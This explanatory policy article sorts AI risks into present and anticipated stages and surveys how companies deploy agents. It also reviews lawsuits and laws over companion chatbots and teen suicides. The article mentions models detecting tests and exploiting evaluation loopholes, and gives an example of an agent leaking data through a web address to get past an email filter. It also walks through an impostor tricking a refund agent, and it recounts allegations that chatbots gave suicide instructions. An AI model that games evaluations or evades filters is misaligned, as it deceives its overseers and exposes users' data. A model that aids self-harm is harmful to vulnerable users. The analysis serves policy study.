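# Present or anticipated: deciding which AI risks exist now and fitting rules to real systems

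## What makes an AI risk present or anticipated

A risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is present if a system exists with the capability and access to cause the harm, even if nobody has recorded any harm yet. People already use AI to clone voices for fraud and to make fake sexual images, and chatbots already give false medical advice. A risk is anticipated if the harm would require a capability or access that no current system has, but that there are grounds to expect. When governments decide which systems their rules should cover, they can err by regulating systems that nobody has built or by leaving systems in daily use without rules.

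The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, contains an early example of a rule for a machine that nobody had built. Members asked the European Commission to prepare legislation on damage that robots cause. Under existing rules, a manufacturer, owner or user could be held liable if they could have foreseen and avoided a robot's harmful behaviour, but members reasoned that if robots made their own decisions, those rules would no longer identify anyone who had to pay. They listed six remedies for the Commission to study. Five were compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who pay into it, a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was a new legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots would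 become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Before the vote, VDMA, a German industry body that represents Siemens and the robot maker Kuka among others, had already objected that the draft was too complicated and too early (Fortune, 2016). In March 2018, the law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create an electronic legal person (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics supported it (Euronews, 2018). They called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". Their main factual objection was that the proposal rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of robots (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science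 fiction*). They also argued that legal personality for a robot could breach human rights law. Improvements in robots would weaken the objection about capabilities but not the one about human rights.

The charge is fair against the sixth remedy, electronic personhood, but somewhat unfair to the resolution as a whole. Members wrote that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human. They wanted legislation on questions foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, and they asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" electronic personhood alongside the other remedies. Insurance and registration could have applied to robots on sale in 2017, while electronic personhood assumed a kind of system that nobody had built or run.

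The 10 to 15 years end between 2027 and 2032, and part of what members foresaw already exists in a different form. They described machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes current AI systems that send emails, execute trades and modify databases without a person mediating each step. These systems are software, so a legal definition based on the Parliament's proposed characteristics of a "smart robot" would have excluded them, because those characteristics included "at least a minor physical support", meaning a body of some kind.

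### Four stages

Asking whether a technology "exists" is too coarse, because a laboratory result and a product with a million users both exist. An AI system needs both capability and access before it can do a given harm. Capability is what the system can do when somebody tests it well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Access is the people, networks, tools and data that the system can reach. Sorting risks by these two conditions, and then by whether anyone has recorded harm, gives four stages. This arrangement is original to this reference.

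1. No system has the capability that the harm requires.
2. Some system shows the capability in tests, but no system that has it also has the access it would need.
3. A system with the capability also has the access. Nobody has documented harm.
4. Somebody has documented harm.

Risks at stages 1 and 2 are anticipated, and risks at stages 3 and 4 are present. An anticipated risk also needs stated grounds, such as a trend in test results or a known mechanism. It may still be what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether its true size is zero.

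Access decides whether a risk is at stage 2 or stage 3, and it can change within a day. If a company has a model that can move money competently in a test environment, the risk of a wrongful transfer becomes present when the company gives that model a login to its payment system, without any advance in research. Taking the login away makes the risk anticipated again. Access to open-weight models can't be reversed this way, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that nobody can then withdraw all the copies.

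Whether a risk is classified as stage 1 or stage 2 depends on how good the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A risk classified as stage 1 may therefore belong at stage 3, since a company that has missed a capability has no reason to restrict access to it. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models could provide it.

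A classification also needs a date. In January 2025 Bengio counted scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations among the established harms of general-purpose AI, and AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was gradually emerging. He also reported broad consensus that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On that judgement, loss of control was a stage 1 risk in early 2025. Thirteen months later Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Hacking had changed category in just over a year, so an undated assessment can mislead later readers.

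### Incidents, hazards and the size of a risk

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has official definitions of two related terms, "AI incident" and "AI hazard". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and proposes 29 criteria for reporting such events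 across countries.

A documented incident puts a risk at stage 4. Hazards are harder to place. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, and in a typical near miss the system had both the capability and the access to do harm, which is stage 3. But they also count elements of a system's design and training, at any point in its life, so a laboratory test in which a model displays a dangerous skill could qualify too, and that is stage 2. Stage 1 lies mostly outside the definition, because without a capable system there is little development, use or malfunction to point to. The OECD's term "hazard" therefore covers both anticipated and present risks. Somebody who reads that a kind of hazard is common still has to check whether the systems involved have the access to do the harm.

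Under the definition of an incident, a risk can be present without a production system, meaning an AI system in regular use with real users, data and permissions. Perset and Aranda note that development can do harm before anyone deploys the system broadly, since a developer who trains a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright. This harm depends on the developer's access to the material.

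Records of harm are incomplete, so stage 3 appears to contain more risks than it does. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the organisation collects cases from the news. Language models sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If articles about the same event receive different labels, the event takes the most common one, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled that way. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is poorly suited to harms that come to light months later, for example in a lawsuit. The OECD plans to add court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities. It also acknowledges that its records probably cover only a subset of what happens, so the lack of a recorded harm is weak evidence that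 a system with capability and access has done none.

The four stages do not measure how bad a risk is. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an introduction to the definitions, describes risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. An explosion at a chemical plant, for example, is a greater risk if the plant stands in a densely populated area. If a shop's chatbot misquotes a refund and costs a customer five euros, the financial harm makes the event an incident and the risk present, but hardly anyone would want a statute about it. Perset and Aranda therefore grade seriousness separately. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident, so a hazard can be serious before anyone has been harmed. Perset and Aranda add that small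 incidents can accumulate into a serious one, so a present risk should not be ignored merely because each case is minor.

An anticipated risk may be close to certain, for example if a capability has improved in every round of tests and companies have announced that they will connect it to live systems. Other anticipated risks are remote, or experts disagree about how far off they are. In the 2025 review, some experts thought the danger from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was decades away, while others expected that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

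A legislature needs to know both whether a risk is present or anticipated and how large it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a present risk has a 90% chance this year of causing €1 million in losses, and an anticipated risk has a 2% chance of causing €1 billion. The expected loss is €0.9 million for the present risk and €20 million for the anticipated one, so on these figures the anticipated risk deserves more money and attention. But the 2% is a forecast and may be off by a factor of ten either way, while the 90% can rest on a count of cases. If the true chance were a tenth of the forecast, the anticipated risk would still have the larger expected loss, at €2 million, but at a hundredth its expected loss would fall to €0.2 million, below that of the present risk.

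### Two ways a rule can miss

A legislature can correctly judge whether a risk is present or anticipated and still write a rule that does not fit real systems. McCann distinguishes what a system that acts on the world can do from what its rules cover. Its capabilities depend on how it is built, including its programming language, its interfaces and the outside services it can reach, while policy determines what its rules cover. Different teams maintain the two on different timetables, so they rarely match. Where they overlap, rules govern real capabilities. McCann attributes incidents to capabilities that no rule covers, and he calls rules about things the system cannot do governance "theater".

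His example is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions on its own, with tools for sending emails, querying a database and browsing the web. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent finds that it can fetch sensitive data from the database, write the data into a web address and open that address with the browsing tool. The data leave the company without passing through the filter, and no other rule covers this kind of leak. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, though this agent has no way to obtain any.

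Legislation can fail in two corresponding ways. One is a capability without a rule, where a system can do something that no requirement covers. The other is a rule without a matching system, where a requirement targets something no covered system can do. Electronic personhood would have been a rule without a matching system if the EU had enacted it in 2018. Adding rules does not necessarily help. McCann argues that when people find a gap, they add another filter or compliance check, which tends to cover a few more capabilities that systems have and a few more that the systems lack. AI makes the mismatch worse because an agent can combine its tools in sequences that its designers did not foresee, and the number of combinations grows with every tool. A web server's capabilities, by contrast, change only when somebody updates its code.

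McCann writes for a vendor, Mashin, Inc., and his paper recommends an architecture in which programs can only request actions and a single checkpoint carries them out or refuses. He argues for it from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Compliance with a policy is such a property, so no checker that judges programs by their behaviour can be right about all of them. The argument is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's subtitle suggests by referring to structural failure. McCann grants that several imperfect checks together can make a system safe enough for many uses, and that his architecture would faithfully enforce a bad policy. Legislators also do not need a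 perfect checker, because a court can judge an action after the event.

The picture of two boundaries does not depend on the theorem or the architecture. McCann applies it only to actions and sets aside outputs such as a chatbot's words or a fake image. Many AI laws deal with outputs, so the picture has to be extended to cover them.

He also grants that a rule for an absent capability may prepare for one that people expect, but he objects that in the meantime it prevents nothing and can give a false sense of coverage. The concession deserves more weight than he gives it, because his picture shows a single moment and legislation takes years. Every safeguard has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a legislature that waits for the capability to arrive will have the safeguard two years late. A rule without a matching system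 counts as preparation when the capability is likely to arrive within the lead time and the drafters have described it well enough for the rule to cover it. The 2017 description of robots fails at least the second condition, because of what the word "physical" would have excluded.

### The evidence dilemma

Judging when a capability will arrive takes evidence, which tends to come late. Bengio described this "evidence dilemma" in 2025. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if capabilities leap suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the passage when discussing the choice policymakers face. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma: acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions,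 and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious harm. The new wording adds the risk that an ineffective measure stays in place.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an earlier version of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can change a young technology cheaply but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge had this gradual embedding in mind, while Bengio's example in 2025 was a sudden leap. When a technology is becoming embedded gradually, a government does best to keep its options open and its decisions easy to reverse, but for a sudden leap it needs safeguards that already work when the leap happens. The 2026 wording also applies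 Collingridge's worry to the law itself, since firms and officials build their routines around a statute much as they do around a technology, and a poor statute can be hard to remove.

Bengio suggested in 2025 that some arrangements may ease the dilemma. A developer or government can agree in advance on safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or require evidence of safety before a model's release. Process rules, such as a duty to report test results, can help produce this evidence.

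The severity of the dilemma depends on the stage. At stage 1 nobody can observe the capability, and the argument is about forecasts. At stage 2 tests have shown the capability, but it is still uncertain who and what the system will reach, which companies and governments partly decide. At stage 3 the system has both the capability and the access, and the missing evidence is a record of harm. Asking for more evidence at that point means waiting until the system hurts someone, which can be reasonable when the harm would be small and easy to repair but is much harder to defend when the first documented case could be a death.

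## AI agents that companies actually run

Many companies have already connected AI agents to customer records, mailboxes and production software, so a wrongly sent email or a leaked file is a present risk. But surveys and usage records suggest that most of these agents work in short runs and under supervision. A rule that assumes an AI system runs a whole department by itself would apply to few of them, if any.

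### How developers build and check agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 survey responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

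The interviews help explain the short runs. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fix the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each task but can't change the goal. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated checks vet its work before anything reaches production. Another can read a production system but not modify it, so it writes bug reports for engineers.

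Fourteen of the 20 teams steer an off-the-shelf model with written instructions and do no further training. Fifteen have no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and rely on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their checks, 74% have people verify the output, and about half use a second model to judge it, mostly alongside a human check.

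An agent that takes only four steps can still have broad access to data. It can read a medical record in its first step, for example, and Pan and colleagues also found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data.

These figures probably make the field look better than it is. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, Berkeley events and an online course, and companies decided whether their teams could talk. A team whose agent had failed badly had little reason to volunteer. Pan and colleagues also warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a smaller and later study, also suggests that companies mostly run fairly simple systems. Participants from twelve companies placed their most advanced production use on a scale that runs up to Level 5. Seven companies were at Level 1, with assistants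 that write or explain code, and four were at Level 2, where agents do bounded tasks such as code review. The remaining company was at Level 3.

### What usage records add

Developers of AI models can observe some of what agents do directly from their own traffic. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its traffic. Each call is a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to run code or send a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

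Claude produced these classifications. When Anthropic checked some by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic also sees only its own customers' use, and it can't tell whether an agent's financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether somebody reviewed an action later, outside its view.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often,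 in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it is also limited to Claude Code.

Anthropic concludes that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but there is some outside support. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overreached, a human had usually explicitly approved the action.

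Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, looked instead at the tools agents use, across vendors. *How are AI agents used?* covers 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyse data. Others, which Stein calls action tools, change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but Stein can't see whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool. The data also exclude private tools that companies write for their own systems, and a shop's refund tool is likely to be one of those.

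### What the products allow

A product may permit far more autonomy than most buyers use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet give the user little opportunity to intervene during a task. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works with no human involvement.

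This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable version of an agent that a customer could readily set up, while Pan and colleagues asked what builders had chosen to run. Those versions can differ by a single setting. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents require a person's approval by default, but a customer can let automatically triggered agents work in the background without it. Anthropic says models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, and calls this wider gap a "deployment overhang". Companies can narrow that gap by changing settings, so a rule about unsupervised agents may very quickly apply to a system in use, even if it applied to none when it was written.

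A ban on "fully autonomous AI" also needs to define the term, because depending on the definition it could cover a product already on sale or no existing agent. Staufer and colleagues use a scale on which an agent has full autonomy if the user only observes, and they place Comet, a browser, at or near that level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reserves its top level for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agent is in operation.

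Developers publish little about their agents' safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had no documented way. The index relies on what developers publish, and its compilers did not test the agents, so an agent may have safeguards that the index doesn't record.

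The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents made for one specialised field. Agents inside the companies that develop the most advanced models are among the least visible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that these companies tell policymakers what permissions their agents have to run experiments without human approval, and which decisions the companies will never delegate. Until they do, outsiders can't say how closely the agents at these companies resemble the supervised agents in the surveys.

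### How many companies run them

The reported share of companies that use agents depends heavily on what the survey asks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps on their own. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

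The 40% figure is for "at least one function", which makes adoption look broader than it is. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the survey's figures for individual functions across organisations of all sizes: 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. Deloitte asked a stricter question and also got a lower figure. Only 15% of the 501 senior US business leaders it surveyed between April and June 2026 reported multiple agents working together at scale, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

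The newest figure comes from a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, reported by Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. In August, 56% said that they already let some changes go into production on automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop this large in one month may reflect who answered as much as any change of policy. Because the question combines current practice with plans, a legislator can't tell how many of these organisations already allow changes without human review.

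Respondents may not know what their own agents do. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked about this in two ways. When people could tick a list of things their AI tools can do, 32 of 33 reported at least one ability to execute actions. When a single question asked about both execution and human control, four of ten respondents were unsure and only one reported unsupervised execution. Neither set of answers establishes how much supervision there was.

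### An inventory for one agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, claim that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access. A company can find out by making an inventory for each agent, with separate columns for what the agent can do and what it can reach. The company then checks the inventory against its rules and the rules against the inventory. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a framework with a similar division, in which an agent's capability level informs but does not determine how much autonomy the company allows.

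Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent can read orders, send email and issue refunds of up to €100 each.

| Tool | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Finds an order and summarises it | Every customer's name, address and purchases |
| Email | Writes fluent text on any subject | Any email address, with no human review before sending |
| Refund | Works out whether a refund is due, with some errors | The payment system, up to €100 per refund, paid to the account on the customer's record |

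The shop also has a ten-line policy for all its AI systems. The numbered rows in the next table are the lines of that policy, and the lettered rows are things the agent can do that the policy doesn't cover. The last column shows the marks after the shop adds a tool that edits customer records, including email addresses and refund accounts.

| Policy line or capability | With three tools | With the record-editing tool |
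|---|---|---|
| 1. A manager must approve refunds above €100. | Matched | Matched |
| 2. Staff must ensure that customers know when AI is writing to them. | Matched | Matched |
| 3. AI may use personal data only for the request in hand. | Matched | Matched |
| 4. A person must approve any AI action that nobody can undo. | Matched | Matched |
| 5. AI may not give legal advice. | Matched | Matched |
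| 6. AI may not change a customer's record unless the customer confirms. | Rule without a matching system | **Matched** |
| 7. AI-generated images must carry a label. | Rule without a matching system | Rule without a matching system |
| 8. AI may not reject job applicants. | Rule without a matching system | Rule without a matching system |
| 9. No AI system may retrain itself without the board's approval. | Rule without a matching system | Rule without a matching system |
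| 10. Staff may not paste confidential data into public chatbots. | Rule without a matching system | Rule without a matching system |
| A. Issue many small refunds | Capability without a rule | Capability without a rule |
| B. Act on a request without checking who sent it | Capability without a rule | Capability without a rule |
| C. Promise a customer a discount or a replacement | Capability without a rule | Capability without a rule |
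| D. Pay a refund into an account that it has just changed | Not possible | **Capability without a rule** |

A rule counts as matched if the agent could take the action it restricts once somebody removed the safeguard that enforces the rule. Line 1 is therefore matched, even though the agent can't issue a refund above €100. The cap is there to enforce that line, and an engineer could raise it by changing a setting.

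Line 4 is matched, and the shop is breaking it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and this agent sends every email without approval. Irreversible actions were under 1% of Anthropic's sample, but this agent takes them every day, so an average across all agents is a poor guide to any one of them. The shop could have staff approve each message, though Yan's experiment suggests staff would let many bad ones through. It might do better to narrow line 4 to messages that promise something of value.

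Line 5 shows why capability needs its own column. The agent has no legal tool, but because its model can write about anything, it can still tell a customer how consumer law applies to returns.

Lines 7, 8 and 10 match nothing in this agent, but the shop may also run an image generator or recruitment software, and its staff may use chatbots. It should check the inventories of all its systems before deleting a line. If none of those systems can retrain itself, line 9 is worth keeping only as preparation, and only if the shop expects to buy a system that can.

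The shop is most exposed where the agent has capabilities that no rule covers. The €100 cap applies to each refund, so an agent that wrongly issues 500 in a day could cost the shop up to €50,000. Line 3 limits how the agent uses personal data but doesn't require it to check who is asking, so a stranger who knows a customer's name might get her address.

The record-editing tool changes only two marks, but together those changes make fraud possible. An impostor writes in a customer's name and asks for a new email address and a new refund account. The agent changes the email address first. It then asks for confirmation, as line 6 requires, but sends the request to the new address, and the impostor confirms. The agent changes the refund account. A day later the impostor complains about a late parcel, and the agent pays €90 into the new account.

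Nobody altered the refund tool. It had been fairly safe because refunds could only go to an account that the agent could not change, and the new tool removed that protection. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the general problem, in which a series of individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. The shop can fix this by sending the confirmation request to the old address and holding refunds for two weeks after any change of account.

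### When agents combine tools in unplanned ways

Someone could object that the inventory is out of date as soon as the agent finds a new combination. With three tools and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of tool use. A fourth tool raises the figure to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, without counting the different inputs the agent could type into each tool. McCann warned about this growth, and no company can write a rule for every sequence.

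The inventory only has to list what each tool reaches, though, not the possible sequences. If none of the agent's four tools connects to the shop's payroll, the agent can't read it, whatever order it uses them in. Many agents also have little choice about the order, as in the 16 fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found. Shorter runs also have fewer possible orders, only 1,024 with four tools and five steps.

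This answer works for narrow-purpose tools, but much less well for a tool that controls a web browser or runs any code the agent writes. The access column for an unrestricted browser would have to list most of the web. Stein attributes the rise in action tools to general-purpose tools of this kind, so the objection is getting stronger. A company can restore a useful limit by restricting the browser to approved sites, but this removes some of the browser's appeal.

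An inventory can go out of date even when nobody adds a tool. A vendor may replace the model, which changes the capability column, or an engineer may widen a login, which changes the access column. After either change, the company should check the agent against the rules again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes scoring an agent partly by the tools that the company has registered for it, whether or not the agent uses them. Under that method, the shop's agent would receive a new score when the record-editing tool arrived, before any fraud occurred. The company also needs activity logs, because the list of tools would not reveal a gradual change in supervision, such as the shift towards automatic approval among Claude Code's experienced users.

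Rules about outcomes work better for unplanned combinations of steps than rules about single steps, though someone still has to anticipate the outcome. A two-week hold on refunds to a changed account works however the agent arrived at the refund, as long as the payment system enforces the hold. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the vendor Kovant, similarly argues in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026) that the controls that interrupt a bad action should be independent of the agent.

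Legislatures can't amend a statute every time companies connect a new tool to their agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that legislators tend to write AI laws for the capabilities of their time. For company agents, a law that requires an up-to-date inventory and limits particular outcomes would probably last longer than one that lists the tools an agent may use.

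## Companion chatbots and self-harm

A companion chatbot is a product that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. It can harm them through conversation alone, without access to payment systems or customer databases. By the end of 2022, Character.AI and ChatGPT, which could both hold long personal conversations, were open to the public. Most AI rules that legislators were drafting at the time dealt with other uses. The EU AI Act's high-risk categories, for example, include recruitment and credit scoring but not companionship.

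### The deaths and the lawsuits

Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after opening a Character.AI account. Her family alleges that a chatbot called "Hero" used role play and affirmation to isolate her from them (Nhando, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, 2026). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died in 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with another Character.AI chatbot. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She has said that hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide.

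Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed suicide instructions, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, yet never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death, blames his "misuse" of the product, and points to suicidal thoughts that began when he was 11. The chat logs cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

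The later suits also concern adults. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, in November 2025. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death that April. They say he had no history of mental illness or heavy use, and that ChatGPT alerted nobody after he asked it about ending his life, 23 days before he died (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). By 1 December 2026 the number of coordinated suits against OpenAI had reached 33, according to a small local news site (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general had filed separate suits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another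 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Courts have decided little despite the number of suits, and none of the decisions described here settles whether a chatbot caused a death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that free speech law protects a chatbot's output (Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*). In January 2026 she dismissed the case because the parties had agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). In April 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but he decided only that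 it could run alongside a state case about the same deaths (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

### The rules that followed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an inquiry into companion chatbots and children on 11 September 2025, 22 months after Juliana Peralta's death. It named Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and asked how they limit harm to young users. A year later the FTC confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies over consumer risks. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations.

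California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Chinese internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide plan.

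The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and make companies verify ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after an amendment limited age verification to companion chatbots and dropped a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human (Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026)). A competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental controls and consent. The House passed its own child safety package on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described its future as unclear. In August a Senate committee advanced four different proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

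The definition of a companion chatbot determines whether these rules cover the products in the lawsuits. The GUARD Act covers chatbots "designed to simulate" friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Adam Raine, Austin Gordon and Mathias Habib all used ChatGPT, which OpenAI could argue it designed as a general assistant. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover the most widely used chatbot, even though it can simulate friendship. SB 243 instead covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, a definition that fits ChatGPT better.

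*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) argues that people often find emotional support by accident while using a general assistant for a task. It cites a 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Participants' preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. A definition of companion chatbots based on what the company intended would miss users who come to depend on a general assistant in this way.

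### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

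These figures measure how common distress is among ChatGPT's users. To find out what ChatGPT causes, researchers would also need to know how many of the same people would have been suicidal that week without it. A crisis helpline would record a far higher share among its callers because people call when they are already in distress. ChatGPT may attract people who are already in distress, make some of them worse and help others, and researchers can't separate these effects using the 0.15% figure alone. A rise in the figure might only mean that more distressed people had started to confide in ChatGPT.

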